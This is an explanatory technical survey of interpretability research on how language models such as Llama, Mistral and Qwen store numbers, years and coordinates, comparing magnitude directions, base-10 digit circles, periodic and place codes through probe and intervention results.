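# How language models store numbers, years and coordinates: magnitude directions and base-10 digit codes

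## Ways a number can be stored in a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Much of what it has to keep track of is ordered, such as prices, ages, years and latitudes. The network represents these quantities in its activations, long lists of real numbers that it computes afresh for every text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, disagree about how activations represent such quantities. Some find numbers laid out along a line, as on a ruler. Others find the base-10 digits, each stored separately. Still others find waves of several periods that together determine both the size of a number and its last digits. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) calls the resulting picture contradictory and argues that the disagreement comes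 from the methods more than from the models.

### Hidden states and how to read them

A language model does not receive letters. A tokenizer, a fixed program that runs before the network, cuts the text into tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks, runs of digits. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of fixed length, and passes it through a stack of layers. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the vector has 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers. The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is the hidden state. A layer does not replace it but adds to it, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the step as

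hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, aₗ is what the layer's attention heads bring over from this and earlier tokens, and mₗ is the output of a small network (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that works on one token at a time. Since everything accumulates in one running sum, researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream at that point.

All parts of the model write to the same 4,096 entries, so a number's value shares them with whatever else the model has computed about the token and need not have any entry to itself. A direction, which is a vector v of length one, is therefore a more useful unit than a single entry. The position of a hidden state h along v is the dot product v·h. The linear combinations of a few directions form a subspace, such as the plane spanned by two directions.

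A linear probe is a search for such a direction. The researcher collects hidden states for many inputs with a known label, say the value of a number, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes as close as possible to the label. With thousands of weights to adjust, a good fit on those same inputs means little. What counts is R² on inputs that the fit did not use:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the labels from their mean)

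R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the mean every time. A high R² shows that a quantity can be read from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) gives this warning about its own probes for places and dates.

To find out which stored information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on two inputs, replace part of the hidden state in one run with the same part from the other, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the carried one in 17 + 25. If two particular directions hold the carry, replacing their values with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The interchange intervention accuracy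 is the share of such replacements that produce the predicted output.

Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, requires no starting hypothesis about the quantity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as a network that learns to rebuild the activations at one place in a model while only a few of its many latents are active on any given token. Each latent has one non-negative activation and one direction, and the rebuilt hidden state is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its activation.

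### One number, one token or three

Tokenizers split numbers differently. Llama 3 has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so "375" is one token. Mistral 7B, a model of similar size, has one token per digit, so it receives "3", "7", "5". Levy and Geva (2024) chose these two models for that contrast in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026), the Qwen models also use one token per digit, while OpenAI's recent open models have tokens for all numbers of one to three digits. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that GPT-3's older tokenizer built its vocabulary from the frequency of character sequences, so a number like 710 could have its own token while 711 did not.

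Llama 3 also needs several tokens for numbers above 999. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so the year 1987 becomes "198" and "7". The hidden state on "198" cannot contain the 7, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For the same reason, Mistral 7B can hold the whole of 375 in a hidden state only once it reaches the final "5" and attention has copied over the earlier digits.

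Separate digits found in a hidden state of Mistral 7B could be carried over from the input, because its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. In Llama 3 they could not, because a number such as "375" is a single token, and *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses multi-digit tokenizers for this reason. Llama 3 looks up its starting vector for "375" in a table with one entry per token. The token itself doesn't indicate that 374 is the number before it or that 325 shares two of its digits, so if the hidden states reflect either fact, the model learned it in training. The tokenizer also affects how many digits the model must have ready when it answers. Llama 3 writes a three-digit answer in one step and so needs all three digits at once, as *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) observes, whereas a single-digit model can write the hundreds digit first and leave the rest for later steps.

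### Written and recalled quantities

The debate often conflates two cases. In one, the text contains the number in digits, like "375". In the other, the text contains only a name, such as "Cleopatra" or "Los Angeles", and the model has to supply the year of death or the latitude from what it learned in training. Levy and Geva studied written numbers and found evidence for storage as digits, while Gurnee and Tegmark studied names and titles and found evidence for storage along a line. Because the two papers studied different cases, their results contradict each other less directly than they seem to.

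There are reasons to expect a model to store written numbers differently from quantities it recalls. The text supplies the digits of a written number, and the model may need them for exact arithmetic, where 374 instead of 375 is wrong. When the model recalls a latitude from a city's name, the text supplies no digits, and the model may never have to print the latitude. For most purposes, a rough position on a scale is enough, for example to place Oslo north of Rome. Some quantities fit neither case. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies one of them, the number of characters so far in a line of text, which the model has to count for itself.

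### Four candidate encodings

Write n for the quantity. On the simplest proposal, the magnitude direction, the hidden state's position along a single direction is

p(n) = a·n + b  or  p(n) = a·log n + b

At a minimum, a number line must preserve order. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) use the term when a projection onto one dimension keeps larger numbers on the same side of smaller ones. Linear and logarithmic scales both do this, but they space numbers differently. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between n and n + 1 shrinks roughly as 1/n, and 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Logarithms also require positive numbers, so a logarithmic scale for latitudes, which can be zero or negative, would need a different starting point.

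A digit code stores each base-10 digit in its own plane, with the ten digit values arranged on a circle. Levy and Geva's formula for a digit t is

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

A three-digit number then occupies three circles and six dimensions. The values 9 and 0 are neighbours on each circle.

A periodic code also uses circles, but the whole number goes into the formula instead of a single digit. For each period T it has the pair

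(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

Kantamneni and Tegmark represent a number n using circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Period 2 separates odd from even, period 10 tracks the last digit, and period 100 tracks the last two digits. They add n itself as another component and call the result a helix, because a point that circles while moving forward traces a corkscrew. A weight matrix sets each circle's size and where it lies in the hidden state.

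In a place code, finally, many units divide the scale among themselves, and each responds most strongly near a preferred value cᵢ. A bell curve is a convenient form:

rᵢ(n) = exp(−(n − cᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²)

where σᵢ is the width of the range to which unit i responds. The name comes from place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular spot; Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues draw the comparison for sparse latents that each respond to a range of character counts. Neuroscientists had a version of this dispute much earlier. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, set neurons whose firing rises or falls steadily with the logarithm of a number against neurons tuned to particular numbers. The steady kind, they note, suits judgements of larger and smaller, and the tuned kind suits judgements of same and different.

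### The example of 375

The distance between two stored numbers depends heavily on the encoding. The distances below assume circles of radius 1, a linear scale with one unit per number, natural logarithms, and place units at every multiple of 25 with a width σ of 25. Distances are comparable only within a row because the scales differ between rows.

| Encoding | 375 and 374 | 375 and 325 | 375 and 275 | 199 and 200 |
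|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude direction, linear | 1 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Magnitude direction, logarithmic | 0.003 | 0.143 | 0.310 | 0.005 |
| Digit code | 0.62 | 2.00 | 0.62 | 1.07 |
| Periodic code (2, 5, 10, 100), no line | 2.40 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.40 |
| Place code | 0.04 | 1.50 | 1.87 | 0.04 |

On a magnitude direction, 375 lies at 375 if the scale is linear, or at log 375 ≈ 5.93 if it is logarithmic. On either scale it is close to 374 and much farther from 325. On the logarithmic scale, the step from 199 to 200 is nearly twice as long as the step from 374 to 375, but both are tiny.

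The digit code represents 375 as three points, each on a circle where consecutive digits are 36 degrees apart: the hundreds digit at 108 degrees, the tens digit at 252 and the units digit at 180. Changing 375 to 374 moves the units digit by one step, and changing it to 275 moves the hundreds digit by one step. In this code, 275 is therefore as close to 375 as 374 is, although it differs by 100. The 2 in 325 lies directly opposite the 7 in 375, which is as far apart as two digits can be. Going from 199 to 200 changes all three digits, but each moves only one step because 9 and 0 are adjacent on the circle. Comparing 199 and 200 as strings of characters would find no matching digits.

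In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) measure how much two numbers differ as strings of digits by their edit distance, the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The edit distance is 1 between 375 and 325, and 3 between 199 and 200. It can conflict with closeness in value. In their example, 331 is closer to 357 in value but closer to 231 in edit distance.

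In the periodic code's row, 325 is closer to 375 than 374 is. Going from 375 to 374 flips the parity and noticeably shifts the positions on the circles of periods 5 and 10, while going from 375 to 325 changes only the position on the circle of period 100, by half a turn. This ordering depends on the circles having equal radii, and if the circle of period 100 were a quarter larger, 374 would be closer. The distance from 375 to 275 is zero whatever the radii, because all four periods divide 100 and the code repeats. Kantamneni and Tegmark built their addition problems from numbers below 100, where this repetition causes no trouble, but the line in the helix, or some longer period, has to separate three-digit numbers that differ by a multiple of 100.

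Like the magnitude direction, the place code represents nearby numbers similarly, but its distances stop growing for numbers that are far apart. For 375, the unit at 375 responds fully, those at 350 and 400 respond at 0.61, and those at 325 and 425 at 0.14. Once two numbers share no active units, a larger gap between them no longer increases the distance between their codes, so 800 and 900 are both 1.88 from 375.

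Digit codes and periodic codes are easy to confuse, and they partly overlap. The circle for the units digit is the component of period 10. The codes differ in the tens digit, whose circle stays fixed from 190 to 199 and then jumps by 36 degrees, while the component of period 100 turns by 3.6 degrees at every step. But half a turn on either one changes 375 to 325, so an intervention that adds five to the tens digit, the kind Levy and Geva use, cannot by itself distinguish the two codes.

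### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about how many dimensions models use to store a number. The idea of a magnitude direction rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that every representation lies along a line, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) dispute in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues argue on general grounds that one dimension is too few to keep many values apart and that a separate dimension for every value is wasteful. They expect a compromise, a curve that bends through a subspace of a few dimensions (a manifold).

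Several one-dimensional quantities can together fill a larger space, so a feature that spans many dimensions may really be several simpler ones. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. By this test, the digit code splits into three planes when numbers are drawn evenly from 0 to 999, because the digits are then independent of one another. The periodic code does not split as cleanly, because a number's last digit determines whether it is odd.

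The views also differ on which dimensions the model uses. A hidden state with thousands of entries has room for a line and several circles at once, and Levy and Geva allow for redundant representations, so finding one encoding doesn't rule out the others. A model might compare two numbers by their positions on a line and add them by rotating around circles. Finding both encodings with a probe would not show which one the model uses for each task.

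It is also unclear whether models store all ordered quantities the same way. Cacioli applies the same linear and logarithmic distance formulas to numbers, durations and lengths. This is a reasonable way to look for a common form, but there may not be one. Base-10 digits are clearly useful for arithmetic, but much less so for geography. Birth years have something in common with both cases, because the model recalls the year from a name, with no digits to copy, but still has to produce digits when asked for it.

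## The case for a single magnitude direction

Attention heads and MLPs both begin by multiplying the hidden state by a weight matrix, and each row of that matrix computes the hidden state's dot product with one direction. If a quantity lies along a single direction, one row is enough to read it, and adding a multiple of that direction raises or lowers it. A later layer can also find the larger of two such quantities by subtracting one position from the other. If the numbers were stored on circles, the layer would have to combine several circles to do this.

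A single magnitude direction is attractive mainly because it is convenient. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) gives two more general reasons to expect one. Heinzerling and Inui argue that a model that generalises must have representations that reflect the structure of its data, and years and latitudes naturally form a line. They also appeal to the linear representation hypothesis, which would place numeric properties in linear subspaces. But a curve can also keep years in order, and appealing to the hypothesis assumes much of what is in question, so the case has to rest on measurements.

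Most of the measurements come from three studies from 2023 and 2024, on models that are now several generations old. Researchers have since run similar tests on seven- or eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo 2.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names with known positions in space or time. They ran each name through three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and through six smaller models of the Pythia family, and kept the hidden state on the name's last token at every layer. To these hidden states they fitted ridge regressions, which are linear probes with a penalty on large weights. The weights W minimise

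‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A is one hidden state, Y holds the known dates or coordinates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps to keep the probe from fitting noise.

For a date, W is a single column and so a single direction. A place needs two directions, one for latitude and one for longitude. Longitude fits the scheme least well, because it wraps around at 180 degrees, as Heinzerling and Inui acknowledge. Fiji and Samoa are neighbours in the Pacific but lie at opposite ends of the longitude scale.

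For Llama-2-70b, 60% of the way through its layers, Gurnee and Tegmark obtained these scores on names that the probes had not seen:

| List | Names | R², linear probe | R², MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
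| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| *New York Times* headlines, by date | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

New York was the hardest list, since many of its entries are obscure schools, churches and housing projects. Llama-2-7b reached only 0.219 on it, and increasing model size improved the score proportionally more than on any other list.

The MLP probe is a small network with 256 hidden units, which could pick up a curved encoding that a linear probe misses. It did not raise R² by more than 0.02 in any Llama 2 model, and Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly. The comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because the MLP probe can reproduce any linear probe. Where it scores lower, as it does for New York, it must have overfitted, and it may have done so on the other lists too. *Probing for Representation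 Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) re-examines the release dates and American places in Llama-2-7b with a probe that tests for curves directly. Its targets are smooth functions of the date, and it recovers several of them, whereas a plain linear probe would be fitted only to the date itself.

The models seem to compute a place's rough location as soon as they read its name. R² rises over the first half of the layers and then levels off, and it hardly changes when the prompt includes a request for the coordinates. This fits the idea of a general-purpose readout that is available for any later question. The readout is not completely robust, since putting ten random tokens before the name lowers the scores noticeably. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the most precise locations in the later layers of models tuned for geography, so not every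 model levels off halfway. However, it uses an MLP probe and so does not test whether the encoding is linear.

A probe with thousands of weights might also compute a latitude by combining information that the model itself never combines. To limit this, Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the hidden states to their largest principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and fitted new probes to those. As they added components, the predictions fell into the right order well before they reached the right values. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that the model orders places and dates along a few prominent directions, and that the probe needs its remaining weights to convert the model's scale into degrees or years. Heinzerling and Inui report that the full conversion takes 50 to 100 components, although such a quantity should need only one or two. This is partly because the largest components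 separate types of name, such as cities from lakes, and contain little information about position.

None of this shows that the models use the directions. To test that, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for MLP neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. The activation of one neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model sentences about a famous song, a film and a book, each ending in "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values. In all three cases, changing the value could change the decade the model predicted.

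They also set neurons to zero and looked for the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, these were mainly sentences where a town's climate class came next. For another, the next word was often "Europe". Because they list only the ten worst passages for each neuron, the results suggest what kind of information the neuron carries but not how much the model depends on it.

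Gurnee and Tegmark doubt that the model itself represents places by latitude and longitude. They conjecture that it uses a mesh with several levels of detail, in which each place is a weighted mix of the nearest reference points. This would be closer to a place code than to two magnitude directions, but a linear probe could still recover latitude from it by weighting each reference point by its latitude.

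### A map or a list of countries

The same trick works with something much cruder than a mesh. Suppose the model stores only the country that each place belongs to, with a separate direction v_c of length one for every country c, all at right angles to one another. The probe can then choose the weights

w = Σ_c φ_c v_c

where φ_c is the average latitude of the places in country c. The hidden state for a Norwegian town contains v_Norway and none of the other country directions, so w·h comes out at Norway's average latitude. A plot of many such predictions would look like a rough map of the world. Yet the geography would all be in the probe, which learned the averages from its labels.

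Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection against their own result, and they reply by holding out whole blocks of data. They fit the probe without any places in Norway, say, and then use it to locate Norwegian places. If the model stored nothing but country membership, the probe would have had no opportunity to learn φ_Norway and would have to guess. They measure success by the proximity error: the share of all predicted positions that lie closer to a place's true position than the prediction for that place does. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Llama-2-70b the errors are:

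| List | Block | Error with the block included | Error with the block held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

When a country is left out of the probe's training data, the error for that country more than doubles but stays far below chance. The probes tend to put the country in the right direction from the others, but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the model has coordinates of some sort and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They rightly call this weak evidence, because features for belonging to a region that spans several countries could have the same effect. For example, a direction for "Scandinavia"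 would put Norway near Sweden even if the model didn't represent latitude.

The reply is stronger for dates. Leaving out a century of historical figures raises the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, which is hard to explain if each century has a separate, unrelated feature. But most of the omitted centuries have neighbours on both sides, so a probe could interpolate from any smooth encoding, straight or curved.

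A latitude probe might also combine separate directions for different types of name, such as one for cities and another for lakes. Holding out a whole type raised the error on the world list from 0.113 to 0.147. The error rose much more on the entertainment list, from 0.159 to 0.271, although the predictions there largely kept their order.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) strengthens the membership objection by testing the same names with static word vectors instead of a language model. These vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gives an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places in the world and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Llama-2-7B does considerably better, but most of its lead comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. A genuine latitude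 direction should also put Marseille south of Lille, as well as putting both in France. Barenholtz therefore subtracts each group's average, so that only the order within a country or century counts. Every representation does poorly on this measure, including Llama's.

Barenholtz did not reanalyse the American lists. All the places on the United States list are in one country, so country membership cannot explain why even Llama-2-7b reaches an R² of 0.799 on them. State membership could, but the error for a missing state is 0.188, again well below chance, so state membership cannot fully explain the result either. Within New York, the error for a missing borough is 0.433, which is not much better than guessing. Most plausibly, Llama 2 has coarse coordinates that go beyond a list of countries but are not fine enough to locate places within a city.

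### Written numbers on a logarithmic scale

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) applied the same kind of probe to numbers written in digits. They generated 9,000 questions of the form "What is the sum of a and b?", 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits, and ran them through Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral 7B. They fitted one probe to predict a from the hidden state on its last digit, and another to do the same for b. They fitted a third to predict the model's answer from the hidden state on the last token of the question, before the model had written any of the answer.

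Every probe predicted the base-2 logarithm of the number:

log₂ x ≈ w·h + b₀

where b₀ is the probe's constant. "Linearly" in the title therefore describes the map from the hidden state to the label, and not the scale on which the numbers lie. Zhu and colleagues chose the logarithm for numerical stability and did not test it against the raw value.

Some later papers interpret the result differently. Cacioli reports that Zhu and colleagues found linear targets to work better than logarithmic ones, and tries to reconcile this with evidence for logarithmic spacing. The two findings conflict less than this suggests. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) conflicts more directly with the study over the shape of the map between vectors and numbers, because its sinusoidal probes recover numbers from the models' input vectors more accurately than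 a linear regression does.

The probes of Zhu and colleagues reach a very high R² at every layer, but a probe that used only the number of digits would already score about 0.99, because log₂ x spans about 30 units across numbers of two to ten digits. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions do cluster by length, and they don't follow the individual values closely until layer 10. As a control, Zhu and colleagues also fitted probes to random numbers of the same length as a and b. These did consistently worse than the probes for a and b themselves, so the hidden states must contain more than the length.

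The models' activations do not seem to contain the exact value in a form that a linear probe can read. At every layer of every model, fewer than half of the probe's readings came within 1% of the true number, and MLP probes did no better. Even a reading within 1% can be off by 56 for a number like 5,678, which is too inaccurate for exact addition.

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Zhu and colleagues used Mistral 7B and four-digit sums, most of which it gets right. They took the vector d of length one that points along the answer probe's weights and added it to the hidden state in six consecutive layers, for every token that the model generated:

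h′ = h + 2d

The edit counted as a success if the model then gave a larger answer. In layers 14 to 19, it succeeded on 73% of 1,000 questions, far more often than a control edit that only lengthened the hidden state. For 2936 + 3519, the answer went from the correct 6455 to 12515. The same edit produced gibberish in layers 0 to 5 and did not change the answer in layers 25 to 30. Subtracting the vector lowered the answers about as reliably.

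"Larger" is a lenient standard, and a stricter attempt failed. To raise the probe's reading by a chosen amount δ, one can add δw/‖w‖² to the hidden state, because

w·(h + δw/‖w‖²) + b₀ = (w·h + b₀) + δ

The algebra guarantees that the probe outputs the new value, but Mistral 7B still gave the old answer. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a straight push moves the hidden state out of the region the model can process, and that the edit should rotate the state instead. That suggestion fits poorly with a single direction, since rotation is the way to change a value stored on a circle. Another of their results also fits poorly, because replacing the hidden state on one digit of a number changed the sum as if only that digit had changed.

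*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) repeated the logarithmic probe on seven open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The numbers appeared in both ordinary and scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². A probe fitted to both notations in Mistral 7B had an R² above 0.998 and a median error of about 2.3%. On numbers in scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%.

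In one of their checks, a probe fitted only to ordinary decimals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe fitted only to scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. If both probes had found a single direction shared by the two notations, each should have scored about as well on the other notation as on its own. A probe fitted to both notations succeeded, which shows that a shared direction exists, at least for these prompts, but the models evidently also encode other information that predicts magnitude just as well within one notation.

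Yuchi and colleagues also found that the readings are so noisy that comparing them does no better than chance when two numbers differ by less than about 15%. A separate classifier, fitted to the end of the question, picked the larger number more than 90% of the time, so the models appear to compute the comparison as well as store the two magnitudes. Yet when asked outright, the models answered correctly only 50 to 70% of the time. The study did not edit any hidden states, so it does not show what role the magnitude direction plays in those answers.

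### Editing a birth year

Heinzerling and Inui made the most detailed attempt to control a recalled quantity. They asked Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and took the hidden state on the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They labeled each hidden state with the year the model went on to give, even if it was wrong, because they wanted to explain the model's output.

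They then looked for directions with partial least squares, which first finds the direction along which the hidden state's position has the greatest covariance with the label, then adds components to account for what is left. Principal components instead capture whatever makes hidden states differ most, which may have nothing to do with birth years. With 1,000 well-known people, seven components of Llama 2 13B's 5,120-dimensional hidden state predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. Two components were enough for 80% of that, which is still more than a single direction. R² was between 0.79 and 0.84 for death year, latitude, longitude and population, but only 0.43 for elevation.

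Heinzerling and Inui call a representation monotonic if moving further along a direction always goes with a larger quantity. To test this, they add αu to the hidden state, where u is one of the components and α runs in 80 steps across the range found in the data. They edit five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens at once, because later layers can otherwise repair the damage. For Karl Popper, Llama 2 13B gave these birth years, with α scaled to run from −1 to 1:

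| α | Edit along component 1 | Edit along component 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| 0 (no edit) | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

The stated year generally moves later as α rises, but in jumps. On component 1, a push of −0.5 moves Popper's stated birth year back to 1619, but a push of −1 moves it back only to 1815. Although component 1 covaries most with birth year, component 5 gives smoother control over the stated year.

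Heinzerling and Inui score such a series by its rank correlation, which is 1 if the answer rises with every increase in α, whatever the size of the steps. The two columns come from series with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.98. A series can score this highly even when its steps are very uneven. In one of their examples, the unedited model gives the German town of Zittau a population of 40,000. The first step upwards changes this to 10 million, and further steps produce 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion. That series also scores 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model may produce figures common in its training data, such as past populations of China and the world.

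The rank correlation, averaged over 100 people or places not used to find the directions, was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was thus among the easiest quantities to edit, though the components predicted it worst. They predicted longitude well, but it was among the hardest to edit, so a direction that predicts a quantity well may be a poor way to control it.

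Moving the model's representation of a person along the birth-year direction also shifts the year of death it gives, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Some of this is expected, since people born later generally die later. But in Llama 2 7B, the edits moved unrelated quantities almost as consistently as the intended ones, with average correlations of 0.53 for unrelated quantities and 0.65 for intended ones. The gap was wider in the 13B model, at 0.58 and 0.85. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a general scale from small to large, which it converts into years or metres depending on the question. The direction would then represent magnitude in general rather than birth year specifically, which is broader than what they set out to find.

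El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, applied the method to newer models and to a task that requires comparing two recalled values. They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B whether one person was born before another, and pushed the second person's hidden state along the first birth-year component. In roughly the first half of the layers, this flipped the answer much more often than a push in a random direction did. In later layers it had no effect. For latitudes the advantage over random pushes was small, but Llama 3 8B got only 56% of those questions right to begin with, so there was little successful comparison to disrupt. Because the measure counts every changed answer, whichever way it changed, it shows that the direction matters to the comparison, but not that a push toward a later birth year changes the answer the way it should.

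Linear edits may also work on other kinds of position. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) report linear codes for the positions of objects in a described scene, with evidence from both probes and interventions. For written magnitudes, Cacioli found the same dependence on layer depth as El-Shangiti and colleagues. In the early layers, pushing along a logarithmic magnitude direction affected comparisons 4.1 times as strongly as pushing in random directions. In the later layers, where the logarithmic layout is clearest, the ratio was only 1.2.

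## The case for separate base-10 digits

The magnitudes that Zhu and colleagues read from language models were too inaccurate for exact addition, but models of similar size add three-digit numbers almost perfectly. Levy and Geva infer that such models store the exact value in another form, representing each base-10 digit on its own circle.

Their main reason for expecting separate digits is robustness to noise. If 120 is stored as a point on a line and an operation disturbs it by 1%, it may end up at 121, and the model then writes the wrong number. On a digit circle, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, and an error of 1% of a full turn is only 3.6 degrees. As long as a digit has drifted less than 18 degrees, it is still closest to its proper place and a later layer can move it back, so the noise does not build up from one operation to the next.

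For the same protection, a line holding the numbers up to 999 would have to be more than 600 units long to keep them as far apart as neighbouring digits on a circle of radius 1. Levy and Geva presume that the circles have ten places because models often have a use for decimal digits in their training text.

Separate digits protect a number from small amounts of noise, but when noise does push a digit over to its neighbour, the number changes by 1, 10 or 100, depending on which digit moved. Noise on a line should therefore give wrong answers in a bell curve around the right one, while noise on separate digits should give answers with one wrong digit, which may be far off in value.

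### Mistakes in sums and comparisons

Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000 so that each answer was a single token. The model gets about half of such sums right when the numbers have two digits. Around 10¹⁴ of these two-digit sums exist, far too many to memorise. Most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit of the answer, and often not the units digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a wrong answer like 823 or 633 is more likely than 831 or 834. GPT-4o, a much larger model, showed the same pattern on sums of 15 numbers.

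They also asked Llama 3 8B for the larger of two numbers that differ in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right for 94% of the pairs that differ in the units digit, 97% in the tens and 92% in the hundreds. If the model compared positions on a line, it should do best on the hundreds pairs, because those numbers are at least 100 apart, but it did worst on them. The 94% for units is also hard to explain with a line, because Yuchi and colleagues could not use magnitude readings to distinguish numbers that differed by less than about 15%, and 121 and 122 differ by less than 1%.

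### Carries can cause the same mistakes

A missed carry can also make an answer off by exactly 10 or 100, so an error of that size does not have to come from a disturbed digit. *The Lookahead Limitation* tests how far ahead models look for carries when they write a sum from left to right. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit of the answer depends on whether the units produce a carry. A model that looks only one column ahead can't detect that carry, so it may start the answer with 3 instead of 4 and be off by 100.

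For two numbers, only one of the 19 possible column sums leaves the carry undetermined, so a model that guesses in that case should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma 7B got it right 97.1% of the time and Mistral 7B 94.6%. The task gets much harder with more numbers, because 9 of the 37 possible column sums leave the carry undetermined with four numbers, and the same calculation gives 36 of 64 with seven. Models therefore often get carries wrong in Levy and Geva's seven-number sums.

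This weakens the noise argument more than the case for digits. Carries arise only when a model adds column by column, which requires the digits. But the mistakes then come from carrying, so they do not show that the model stores the digits with noise.

The carry may even lie on a line. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token. They define a carry potential Φ, which for the hundreds column of a three-digit sum is

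Φ = t₁/10 + t₀/100

where t₁ and t₀ are the sums of the tens and units columns. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. For 147 + 255, Φ is 1.02 and the carry is 1. For 147 + 252, Φ is 0.99 and the carry is 0. A model that holds Φ as a continuous quantity with a little noise will easily confuse these two cases, and its answer will then be off by exactly one in the hundreds digit.

Qwen3-4B made most of its mistakes where this account predicts them. Most were off by one in a digit, and they were frequent when Φ was near a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two. A model that assumes noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fitted the error rates with an R² of 0.80. Wen and colleagues also rebuilt the answers from probe readings of the last layer. The carry is evidently the weaker part, since 96.0% of digits came out right with the true carry and the probe's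 reading of the column sum, but only 90.5% with the true column sum and the probe's reading of the carry.

Levy and Geva expected that if a model represented numbers as positions on a line, noise would produce a bell curve of errors. That holds if the line represents the whole answer, but if the model uses a line only to work out a carry, noise produces mistakes confined to single digits. Single-digit mistakes are therefore good evidence that the model adds in columns, but much weaker evidence that no part of the calculation uses a line.

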